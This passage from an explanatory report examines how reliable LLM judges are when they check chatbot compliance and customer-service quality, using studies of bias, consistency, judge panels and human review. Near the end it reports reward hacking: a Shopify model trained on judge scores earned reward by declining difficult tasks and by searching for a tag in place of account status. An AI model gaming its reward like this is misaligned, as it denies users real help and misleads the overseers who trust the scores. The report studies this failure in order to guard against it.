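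Finally, FinGuard's documents reflect the law at one point in time, and the team say that the categories and test set will need regular updates as the law changes. Without those updates, a checker trained on an old rule could agree perfectly with equally old labels and still pass a reply that has become illegal. The experts' labels also don't bind regulators or courts, which may interpret the same rule differently when deciding whether the company is liable.

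A bank that builds its own test set can limit these problems by recording the rule, its version, the jurisdiction and the date beside every label. When a regulation changes, the bank's lawyers can find the affected examples and relabel them. They should also keep the replies they disagreed about in a separate set, to see whether the automated judge tends to approve or reject replies when the law is unclear.

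## Repeated runs, changed judges and panels of judges

A company can find some of its judge's mistakes without expert labels by giving the judge the same reply more than once. Testers can simply repeat the run, or they can change the order of the material, the wording of the prompt or the model that does the judging. If a rule has one correct reading and the verdict flips between pass and fail, one of the two verdicts is wrong. If verdicts differ on 10 percent of replies across two runs, at least 5 percent of all the verdicts are therefore wrong.

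Consistency is only a minimum, because a judge can also make the same mistake every time. The Aegix judge gave similar brand scores on repeated runs, but they did not match the human reviewers' scores. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) reports that a small Mistral model answered yes-or-no questions about compliance in three different orders and matched the annotated answers 51.5 percent of the time in all three, about as often as random guessing would.

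### Three runs on questions about the EU AI Act

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a contest in which eight AI assistants answered 110 questions about the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. All three authors work for regenold, which ran and paid for the contest. Each assistant answered every question twice, once as a standalone question and once at the end of a longer conversation in which a simulated user challenged the first answer.

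The judge, GPT-5.4, checked each answer against up to five points that a correct answer had to contain. It also gave a pass or fail for "regulatory tone", meaning professional and clear language. It ran both checks three times at a low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness in a model's output.

Average scores shifted by at most about 2.8 percentage points between runs, or three answers out of 110. More individual answers may have changed, because a new pass cancels out a new fail in the average. Even small shifts in the average can affect a close ranking. In the longer conversations, Pharos Labs' assistant got 86.4 percent of its answers fully right in every run, while Ansvar AI's got between 85.5 and 88.2 percent, so a single run could have put either one ahead.

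A person then reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of them. Two of the 50 came from cases where the three runs had split, each with two passes and one fail. Both times, the verdict drawn for review was a pass, and the reviewer also chose pass. Virgolin and colleagues point out that drawing the fail both times would have given agreement on 48 of the 50. If each draw picked one of the three runs at random, the chance of a perfect score was 4 in 9.

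Either figure is a good result, especially as about half the sample came from criteria that the judge had failed or split on. But the reviewer was checking how the judge applied the criteria, which can themselves be debatable. One question asked whether a system that only sorts information for a high-risk use counts as high-risk itself. To pass, a reply had to give a clear no, and "not necessarily" counted as a failure. The judge, which had been told never to question the criteria, returned a fail in 45 of 48 verdicts. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference, which more runs would not have corrected.

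The tone scores were stable mainly because 99.2 percent of the verdicts were passes. A program that passed answers at random at that rate would give the same verdict three times for about 97.6 percent of answers (0.992³ ≈ 0.976). The prompt's example of bad tone begins "Sure bro", and few commercial assistants write like that. One assistant scored 100 percent for tone in the longer conversations but got only 61.8 percent of its answers fully right.

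The human review also gives little evidence about tone failures, because the reviewer may not have seen any. Of the 15 tone verdicts it included, 14 came from the ordinary sample and one was the split case, which was drawn as a pass.

### What to do with a split verdict

A company that runs its judge several times has to decide how many fails count as a flag. Suppose each run catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant replies, and the runs are independent. With three runs, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

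| A reply gets a flag if | Violations caught | Compliant replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs fail it | 51.2% | 0.01% |
| At least two runs fail it | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| Any run fails it | 99.2% | 14.3% |

Real runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the actual differences are smaller.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, chose the strictest rule, flagging a reply only if every run failed it. Russell (2026) explains in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that false alarms had been taking up analysts' time, and only 0.6 percent of flags were real failures. After MagicSchool adopted this rule, chose a judge model for each criterion and softened the rubrics, that share rose to 49 percent and confirmed false alarms fell by 99 percent.

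The 21 evaluators still caught every case in a set of egregious failures made for the test. That is reassuring about the worst replies but doesn't show how many subtle violations the stricter rule now lets through. Russell's team made three changes together, so the repeated runs alone may not explain the improvement.

For a compliance check, letting a few judges veto a reply may work better than a majority vote. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback. They recognised valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but were much worse at catching invalid feedback. A veto can counteract a shared tendency to approve, which a majority vote would preserve, but it also produces more false alarms.

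### Wording, order, length and formatting

Changing the prompt can affect a verdict more than rerunning the same prompt. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that scores shift with how a question is asked. Dussert used four yes-or-no questions for each compliance criterion. When Dussert shuffled them, the accuracy of Microsoft's small phi4-mini model on privacy fell from 77.5 to 52.5 percent, or from 31 correct answers out of 40 to 21. The test used only ten cases, but the cases and questions stayed the same.

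Order also matters when a judge compares two replies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and four successive releases of a model from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. They swapped the two answers in each pair and counted how often the judge's choice changed. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32 percent of its choices. The MiniMax models changed between 11.7 and 14.7 percent, and the newest release changed the most.

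The researchers tested for length bias by adding the same harmless padding to answers. The measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Across the eight models, the more accurate ones generally changed fewer verdicts when the order of the answers changed (correlation −0.957). A better model reduces the problem, but a company should still present each pair in both orders and treat a changed choice as a tie.

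Some judge models prefer longer answers, while others can prefer shorter ones. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judge models on several sets of answers, including pairs made to test for particular biases. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A company that shortens its chatbot's replies could therefore see its scores fall under one judge and rise under another.

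Formatting had a larger effect than order in the same tests. Soumik measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly favouring formatted text over plain prose, and an order bias of at most 0.04. The low figure for order differs from Yang, Hou and Yang's results, probably because the models and tests differ. A company can check whether formatting affects its own scores by scoring a sample of replies with and without their bullet points and bold type.

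More generally, the text under review can itself sway a judge, so a company needs to check the judge as well as the replies.

### Judges that favour related models

A company may use one supplier's models for both its chatbot and its judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) tested whether this biases the scores, using nine judges and more than 5,000 prompts and answers with expert ratings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of models in the same family, higher than their quality justified. The expert ratings were necessary because a model that rates its own answers highly may simply have written better ones.

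In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) of Google DeepMind found a broader version of the effect, in which judges favoured search systems that used language models to rank results.

Dussert found no such preference among four small models scoring compliance. Phi4-mini scored its own answers lower than the other models' answers, averaging 0.895 compared with 0.940. But its answers had the lowest average score across all the judges, so part of that gap may reflect their quality. Dussert suggests that a checklist may give a judge less opportunity to reward a familiar style, which is plausible but untested.

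The EU AI Act contest could not settle the question for a current judge. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored two systems built on GPT-5.5, but the organisers did not ask the contestants which models they used.

A company can test its judge for favouritism by having people rate replies from two chatbots, one from the judge's own model family and one from another, without knowing which wrote them. If the judge scores its own family's replies 0.5 points above the human ratings and the other family's 0.2 points above, the extra 0.3 points are evidence of favouritism. Switching to an unrelated judge would avoid this effect, though the new judge will have its own errors.

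### When a supplier updates the judge

Suppliers often replace a model with a newer version that does better on public tests. Yang, Hou and Yang's results show why that may not help a particular company. They used four datasets and included two further models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for comparison:

| Dataset | Judge's task | Qwen3, smallest | Qwen3, largest | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
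| LLMBar, 419 pairs | Pick the answer that follows the instruction, with misleading alternatives | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, 894 pairs | Pick the better answer on a range of subjects | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, 1,997 pairs | Pick the answer people preferred | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, 200 answers | Rate technical answers on three levels | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

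The largest Qwen3 model has almost 19 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet it was clearly better on only two of the four datasets. The researchers also compared each model with the next one up, making 18 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two gains remained statistically significant, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. None of the MiniMax updates made a reliable difference to accuracy.

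An update can change a judge's verdicts without changing its accuracy. If the update corrects 40 wrong verdicts and introduces 40 new mistakes, accuracy stays the same but 80 replies have a different verdict. Those could include cases that a compliance officer reviewed last month.

An update to the judge can also look like a change in the chatbot. Suppose the hotel's judge flagged 2 percent of replies in October and 3 percent in November, after the supplier updated the judge's model. If the updated judge flags 2.9 percent of the stored October replies, nearly all of the rise comes from the judge. Without the stored replies, the hotel might spend weeks looking for a fault in its chatbot.

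The hotel still doesn't know whether the new judge is catching more violations or raising more false alarms. It can find out by repeating its tests with planted violations and expert labels. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, software from the research organisation RAND, generates and runs such tests. Companies should also ask suppliers for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, so that they can run the old and new judges side by side.

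The software that processes judges' answers can also change verdicts. When Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate their choices, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points. But their software counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for the first option and didn't record how often this happened, so they don't attribute the gain to the debate. They recommend saving the raw output, whether the software could read it, and any fallback rule it applied.

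### Why more votes may add little

The usual argument for a panel of judges depends on their errors being independent. If five judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang measured where real juries fall between those extremes. They ran the same model several times at a higher temperature and took a majority vote. In their calculation, each item has its own probability q that a vote on it is right:

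q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the accuracy of a single judge and ρ is the correlation between votes. When ρ is close to 0, q is close to p for every item, and the votes are nearly independent. When ρ is close to 1, q is near 0 or 1, so the judge is almost always right or almost always wrong about a given item, and asking it again changes very little.

On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Juries of different models also did worse than independent votes would have.

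### GovLLM: sending disagreement to a person

Dussert, an independent researcher, proposes a different use for a panel. In her open-source system, GovLLM, a large disagreement between judges is a sign that the law may be unclear, so the case goes to a person instead of to a vote. Each judge gives a reply a score from 0 to 1, and the software calculates the variance:

variance = average of (each judge's score − panel's mean score)²

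If the variance reaches a threshold chosen by the company, a person decides. Here is how the rule would work for three hotel replies with a threshold of 0.04:

| Reply | Four judges' scores | Mean | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the cancellation policy correctly | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | No review |
| Offers a refund where "arrival" is ambiguous | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.085 | A person decides |
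| Promises a forbidden refund that every judge misses | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | No review |

The scores combine several criteria, which can hide disagreement between judges. If one judge fails a reply on privacy and passes it on transparency, and another does the reverse, their totals may be identical. Calculating the variance separately for each criterion would fix this. The threshold also has to suit the size of the panel. One judge scoring 0 against three scoring 1 gives a variance of 0.19, but one scoring 0 against eight scoring 1 gives 0.10.

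Dussert tested four small models on 49 annotated cases covering transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and security. With the questions in their original order, the models matched the annotated answers between 51.5 and 71.9 percent of the time. Some models wrote a reason that correctly described a violation and then marked the reply as compliant. A company can search for contradictions like these without annotated answers.

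The best model scored 69.1 percent averaged over three question orders, and averaging all four judges gave 61.8 percent. Assigning each criterion to the model that had done best on it raised the result to 72.6 percent. This figure is probably too high, because Dussert chose the models using the same cases that produced the score. With about ten cases per criterion, some models may have done best on a criterion by chance.

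Specialisation also conflicts with the variance rule. When GovLLM runs live, only one judge scores each criterion, so there is no second score to compare. A company that wants the variance warning has to pay for several judges per criterion, at least on a sample of replies.

Dussert leaves it to future work to test whether disagreement between judges indicates legal uncertainty. Judges can disagree because the law is unclear, but also because one of them is bad at the task, which is often likely with models this weak. In the returns-policy tests, one judge gave much higher scores than two others to the same conversations, which suggests a difference in leniency. A useful test would be to have several lawyers rule on the same cases and check whether the judges disagree most where the lawyers do.

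### When the whole panel is wrong

The third hotel reply shows the more serious weakness. The rule accepts verdicts that the judges agree on, so it depends on agreeing judges usually being right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this at Apple with nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen.

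All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 percent of the time. The items were unusually hard, since a third came from those on which people disagreed most, and a clear company rule should produce fewer shared errors. But GovLLM is supposed to catch the unclear cases.

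Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The panel's k = 9 judges had an average error correlation of r = 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The panel scored 72.0 percent on this dataset, against 71.8 percent for its best member. On two other datasets, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. A panel can still be useful to a company without labelled examples, which can't know which judge is best. Once the company has labels, it may do better to choose one judge.

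Combining judges' votes differently can make a panel more accurate. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate which judges tend to make the same errors and give less weight to their agreement. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports that with ten judges detecting toxic text, the method was 79.2 percent accurate, compared with 69.5 percent for a simple majority. The method needs no human labels, but without them, if all ten judges pass a violation, it cannot distinguish that reply from a compliant one.

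### Google's three-part audit

Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges combines several of these methods, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports:

1. **Internal stability:** teams score the same output several times and calculate the variance. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. **Agreement with people:** teams compare the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, since plain accuracy can flatter a lenient judge.
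3. **Several judges:** teams give each criterion its own judge, as Anthropic recommends, and run at least two different models on the same output to compare the results.

Only comparing a stable judge's verdicts with human ones can show that the judge is wrong. The comparison should use replies that weren't used to write the judge's prompt. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* advises refining the prompt until the verdicts match human ones and then testing the judge on new inputs.

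Google suggests that comparing two models can reveal a decline in scoring quality without immediate human review. This works if only one judge changes, because the two should then disagree more often. It won't reveal errors that both have made from the start. A company should therefore have people read a random sample of the replies that every judge passed, as well as the ones the judges disagreed about. If the reviewers find no violations in 100 replies that every judge passed, the true violation rate among such replies could still be as high as about 3 percent.

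## Customer-service agents: judge verdicts against human transcript review

Having people read whole conversations is the most direct way to check a judge that already runs alongside a working agent. Readers can find faults that nobody planted or wrote a rule for. Three researchers at the company Lumivate did this for *Catching One in Five*, published in June 2026.

### An ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand

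The agent takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin. It searches the menu, fills a cart, answers product questions and accounts for dietary needs. It should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it.

Software generated the test conversations, which the team calls rounds, by combining a scenario, a language, a customer who was anonymous or had saved favourites, and a length of five to nine customer turns. The 34 types of scenario included large group orders, cancellations and complicated diets.

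A judge gave each round a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization. It wrote a reason for each verdict and could note a suspected bug. Failures went into a log, and recurring ones became test cases for later versions.

A separate gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, returned no reply or failed a fixed check in the code. The gate did not use the judge's scores or notes, so a round could fail all three criteria and still pass.

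For comparison, an analyst read the full conversations and the agent's actions in the ordering system. The analyst counted a problem as a "pattern" only if it recurred across rounds, scenarios or languages. This rule guards against overcounting but leaves out one-off mistakes, however serious.

### What the reviewers found and the gate missed

In the first batch of 31 rounds, the analyst found nine recurring problems, of which the automated system had caught two (22 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 6 to 55). In a batch of 100 rounds, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate failed none of those rounds, so it missed all 23 defects. When a gate flags nothing, no statistical correction can recover the true defect rate from its results.

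The round numbers suggest that the first batch is the start of the second. If so, the two problems caught in the first batch must have been found in the judge's log, although the paper credits the gate with catching them. The 22 percent and the 0 percent would then measure different parts of the system.

The team ran a third batch of 160 rounds after fixing some of the earlier problems. Reviewers, one for each scenario type, flagged 147 suspected issues. A verifier tried to refute each one and confirmed 85. Several were old problems that had returned. The paper calls this process "human-in-the-loop", a term that doesn't specify how much of the reading people did.

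The judge's notes tell more about what went wrong. In a set of 220 rounds, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. The team sorted them by keyword:

| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Rounds the gate failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the order | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product knowledge or tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
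| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Only one of the 121 notes under brand voice was about tone. A manager who saw the brand voice score fall would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the checkout.

The Lumivate team conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the rest of the system discarded its observations. That may be right, but nobody checked the 125 notes against the conversations. In a separate exercise, two annotators read 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output and between them found defects in 16 (20 percent), whereas the judge wrote notes in 57 percent of its rounds. Unless the annotators missed many defects or the two sets of rounds were very different, many of the notes were false alarms.

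### Three causes of the missed defects

The disconnected gate is the best-documented cause. In an earlier set, the gate failed 121 of 381 rounds, every time because the agent had returned no reply. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note about quality. Even a judge that caught every planted violation in CompliBench would have produced the same 0 out of 23 here. That result therefore mostly reflects how Lumivate connected its software, and is weak evidence of how well a language model can judge.

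The rubric also lacked categories for many of the defects. Of the 30 recurring problems the reviewers found across all batches, 15 concerned keeping track of the order, respecting limits such as the confirmation step, recovering from a problem, or safety, none of which fits under intent, brand voice or personalization. The judge had to assign these problems to one of the three categories, and brand voice was the vaguest.

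The remaining cause is that the evidence for a defect may be spread over several turns. Anyone can spot a Vietnamese reply in an English conversation by reading it alone. In another test, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, then how much caffeine it contains, then whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally asks the agent to confirm the order. To tell whether the agent confirmed the right thing, a judge has to go back three turns to the price the agent quoted.

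The team rates the judge's ability to catch a defect as "medium" when one reply is enough to reveal it and close to zero when the whole conversation is needed. These ratings are summaries rather than measured rates, and they are hard to reconcile with the notes, most of which concerned the confirmation and cart errors that the judge supposedly misses. Of the three causes, this one has the least evidence.

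### A dairy allergy and a confirmed order

One test conversation shows how the causes can combine. The customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and adds "go ahead and confirm anyway". The team thinks the agent should check the cart for dairy before placing the order.

Suppose the cart contains a latte made with cow's milk and the agent answers, "Done! Your order is on its way." The reply is friendly and does what the customer asked. A reader can see the danger only by checking the reply against the cart and the previous message. Even a judge that checked both would have had no safety criterion on which to fail the reply, and the real judge classified this type of case under brand voice. The gate would pass the round because the agent had replied.

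The customer's "anyway" might mean that they know about the milk and are ordering for somebody else. The coffee brand has to decide whether the agent should warn the customer and then obey, or refuse until the customer changes the drink. Once it has decided, code can do most of the checking by comparing the ingredients in the cart with any allergy on record. A language model would only need to recognise when the customer has declared an allergy.

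### Repairs that nobody has tested on this agent

The Lumivate team propose two repairs, both as hypotheses. The first is to show the judge how the cart, the open order and any declared allergies changed from turn to turn. The second is to add the missing categories to the rubric and fail the round at the gate if there is a failure in any of them or a suspected-bug note. They predict that new categories alone would give defects the right label but catch few additional ones.

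Connecting the notes to the gate is simple but could easily go wrong. With the notes connected, the gate would have failed 125 of the 220 rounds in the set. Somebody needs to read the notes and find out how many are correct before making that change.

In *SAGE*, Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026) of Microsoft tested something close to the other repair. They planted errors in existing collections of customer-service dialogues. In some dialogues, the agent confirmed a booking before the customer had supplied all the details, and in others the system saved a detail that nobody had mentioned. A GPT-4.1 judge then rated each turn with or without a record of what the booking system held before and after that turn.

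The record often didn't help. It lowered the judge's F1 score from 0.923 to 0.834 on one test set, although it raised the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.07 on another. Both models date from 2025, and a current one might use the extra information better.

Breaking the task into narrow checks worked better. Khoury and colleagues used code to compare the booking record with the rules, and small language models to check whether the conversation supported each saved detail. This system beat the best GPT-4.1 judge on three of four test sets and tied on the fourth, though only one of the wins remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the code also looked for errors of exactly the form that the researchers had planted, which gave the system an advantage.

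The ranking reversed when the methods were compared with two people's labels for 200 turns. The GPT-4.1 judge without the record scored 0.904 and the narrow checks 0.825. Nearly all of the difference came from turns where the customer gave a detail and the system failed to save it. The annotators called only 1 of 30 such turns a failure, even though they could see the booking record. A guest who asked for a cot and arrived to find none would probably call it a failure, as the code did.

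### How far the ordering-agent results apply elsewhere

The Lumivate study covers one agent, one brand and one judge. Its generator favours scenarios in which errors develop over several turns, and the team acknowledge that ordinary traffic would contain a larger share of simple mistakes. The counts are small, at nine patterns and 23 defects, and the result of 0 out of 23 depends on one analyst's reading.

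The two annotators who read the 80 rounds agreed on 72 of them (kappa 0.61, interval 0.33 to 0.83). One flagged 15 rounds and the other 9. In seven of the eight rounds where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect. A single reader therefore probably undercounts defects, and the agent may have had more than the study reports.

### Sprinklr's voice agents

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the customer-experience software company Sprinklr, reports a study in which two LLM judges and three trained annotators used the same definitions to score 120 retail and 122 telecom conversations between voice agents and customers. At 10 to 15 conversations a day, one annotator would need roughly 16 to 24 working days to review all 242.

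These are some of the average scores for telecom:

| Measure | Better score | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "User experience": how often customers had to repeat or correct themselves | Lower | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Irreversible actions, such as charges, taken only after confirmation | Higher | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Confirmation requested when required | Higher | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
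| Goal reached after a speech-recognition error | Higher | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Turn efficiency: fewest turns needed, divided by turns taken | Higher | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The user-experience score counts customers' repetitions and corrections, so a high number is bad. The judges' score was about twice the human one, meaning that they rated the experience worse than the human reviewers did. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), the companion paper that introduced these measures, calls it the "User Effort Score" and says it should be as low as possible.

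The safety scores are also easy to misread. Across the three telecom agent setups, human scores on the two confirmation measures were about 3 to 6 times the judges'. Under the Sprinklr team's definitions, a high score means the agent asked for confirmation when it should have, so the judges rated the agent as much less safe than the people did. The team instead interpret the gap as people being stricter about safety. In retail the gap was smaller, with human scores at most 1.8 times the judges'.

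The judges were harsher than the annotators on some other points, but more lenient about whether the agent had reached the customer's goal after mishearing something.

The Sprinklr team suspect that transfers to human staff explain part of the safety gap. When a customer's SIM card is locked, transferring the call to a person may be safe and correct. The team think the judges sometimes credited the agent for this and sometimes penalised it for not completing the task, which fits the low scores. A clearer rubric might fix this, but the team didn't test one.

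These figures all compare averages, so they don't show whether a judge and a person agreed about any particular call. Suppose an annotator finds an unconfirmed charge in calls 1 to 10 out of 40, and the judge finds one in calls 11 to 20. Both give the agent a score of 75 percent, so the ratio between them is 1, yet the judge has missed every bad call. Conversely, a judge that always counts two repetitions where a person counts one has a ratio of 2 to 1 but ranks the calls in the same order.

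The team's suggestion to multiply each of the judge's scores by a correction factor is therefore of limited use. It could bring a monthly average closer to the human reviewers' average, but a supervisor would still not know which customers had been charged without their confirmation.

The human scores also have problems. The ratios use only one annotator's scores, but all three annotators gave high safety scores in telecom, so the gap there doesn't depend on which annotator was chosen. In retail, the third annotator's averages were identical on all twelve measures under all three set-ups, which independent scoring would be unlikely to produce. The team disclose this and say those scores provide no separate check.

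### How Dropbox connects scores to releases

Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025), in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, describe how Dropbox tests Dash, an assistant that answers questions from a company's files and messages. Dropbox decides in advance what each kind of score can do:

| Kind of check | Example | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the answer cite its source? | The change cannot go ahead |
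| Numerical limit | 95 percent of answers arrive within five seconds | Dropbox blocks the release |
| Rubric score | Tone, formatting | The score appears on a dashboard |

At Dropbox, every proposed code change triggers about 150 test questions, with results in under ten minutes. The company also scores a sample of live conversations. Engineers read 5 to 10 percent of the test suite by hand for each release, and every few weeks the team labels a fresh sample to check whether the judges still agree with people. If they don't, the team changes the judge's prompt or model.

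Tracking tone on a dashboard is sensible, since a slightly stiff reply rarely justifies stopping a release. But this works only if the rubric puts each fault in the right category. Lumivate's rubric would have classed an order placed without confirmation as a brand-voice problem, so it would have gone to the dashboard instead of stopping a release.

Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how often their judges are right. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026), a later account also from Dropbox, gives more detail on method. The company's judges now read the steps the agent took as well as its final answer. Human reviewers write down why an answer failed and assign a code, such as "stale evidence" or "missing context", which is more useful than a low score.

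The team used those labels to tune the judges' prompts, then used the judges to tune the agent's prompts. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26 percent. It's unclear from the account whether the same judges counted the incomplete answers. If they did, some of the improvement could come from the agent's replies matching what those judges score highly.

### Companies whose judges worked well

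Ask DoorDash is the closest comparison to the coffee brand's agent because it also takes food orders over several turns. Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) explain in *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* that, for each criterion, its judge receives the relevant part of the conversation and the agent's actions behind the scenes. The judge grades 2,000 sessions a day, whereas the team used to receive about one piece of feedback a day from staff. The team groups the failures by criterion and looks for a common cause.

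In one case, the daily scores showed that the grocery agent was using programmers' terms with shoppers, such as "fetch" and "in parallel". The developers rewrote its instructions and the problem became less common, first in tests and then in live conversations. Xu and colleagues also say that a meaningful share of the flagged failures were faults in the evaluation, usually false alarms or gaps in the record.

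Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Build, Judge, Optimize*, report how often a judge agreed with human labels on a grocery assistant built by DoorDash and Metis. After they tuned the judge's prompt, agreement rose from 90 to 95 percent on shopping and from 71 to 80 percent on personalization. Agreement on safety was 100 percent before and after, but the paper doesn't report how many of the conversations were unsafe. The overall result is also uncertain, because the rise is from 84.1 to 91.4 percent in the text but from 88.5 to 93.5 percent in the table.

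The scoring scheme has the same weakness as the hotel's weighted total. Even with the right categories, a conversation could score well although the agent ignored a dairy allergy. Dietary preferences are worth 4 points out of 100 and safety 20. A missing item automatically fails the whole conversation, but an ignored diet or a safety failure does not. Herrera and colleagues guard against this later by rejecting any new version of the agent's prompts that does worse on safety.

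DoorDash's support chatbot uses a separate judge for each narrow question, such as whether the chatbot stated something that its records don't support. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, argue that checking one behaviour is much easier than running a whole support conversation. They compare each judge's verdicts with human labels and revise its prompt until precision and recall are high enough. Changes made with this method cut invented statements in simulated conversations by 90 percent, and the team reports that the improvement carried over to real customers. They don't publish the precision or recall that the judges reached.

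Instacart's experience suggests that a judge can find faults that develop over several turns. In *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, Wu describes a customer who asked for a representative, then chose to continue with the chatbot. The chatbot repeated its earlier message about waiting times. The judge failed it for losing the context and for inefficiency, faults that a reader could notice only by seeing the earlier turns.

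Wu reports that the judge had near-perfect accuracy on tone and politeness, and over 90 percent on questions that depend on knowledge of Instacart's business. For example, some questions require knowing that Instacart's shoppers pay with a company card, so a shopper's declined card has nothing to do with the customer's payment method. The judge did less well on conciseness, because people disagreed about it and the models applied a stricter standard of brevity than people did. Instacart uses the conciseness score only to detect large changes.

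None of these accounts gives the number of conversations behind its agreement figures, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. Still, the systems they describe all had three things that Lumivate's lacked: criteria written for the task, engineers who compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, and somebody who acted on the results.

Another risk is that a model trained on judges' scores can learn to exploit flaws in the judges. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes judges for Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants run their online shops. Repeated changes to the judges' prompts raised their kappa with human labels from 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. Shopify then used the judges' scores as rewards in training, and the model sometimes earned them by explaining why it couldn't help instead of attempting a difficult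 task. When a merchant asked for customers whose accounts were enabled, it searched for customers with the tag "enabled" instead of checking the account status.

Shopify updated the judges and the automatic checks to recognise these tricks, which raised the judges' average correlation with people from 0.66 to 0.75. Before the training began, the judges had come close to human agreement on ordinary conversations, but that result didn't cover replies from a model trained on their scores. A company that tunes a chatbot on a judge's scores needs fresh human labels for the new replies.

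## Estimating the true violation rate from an imperfect judge

Dropbox and DoorDash use their judges mainly to find faults and fix them. A compliance officer also needs to know how common violations are, and the share of replies that a judge flags can be very different from the share that break a rule. Suppose the hotel's chatbot sends 100,000 replies, of which 500 break a rule. The judge has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97.

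| | Breaks a rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 450 | 2,985 | 3,435 |
| Judge passes it | 50 | 96,515 | 96,565 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 3.4 percent of the replies, almost seven times the true violation rate of 0.5 percent. Only 450 of the 3,435 flags are correct, a precision of 13 percent, because the 3 percent false alarm rate applies to 99,500 compliant replies. A pass is still informative, because only about 1 in 1,900 passed replies breaks a rule, compared with 1 in 200 of all replies.

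Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1 percent of content breaks a policy, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags wrong. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a more extreme medical example, a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If a test catches every case but has a false alarm rate of 1 in 13,000, only 4.9 percent of positive results are real. Lowering recall from 100 to 90 percent reduces that share only slightly, to 4.5 percent.

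### Working back from flags to violations

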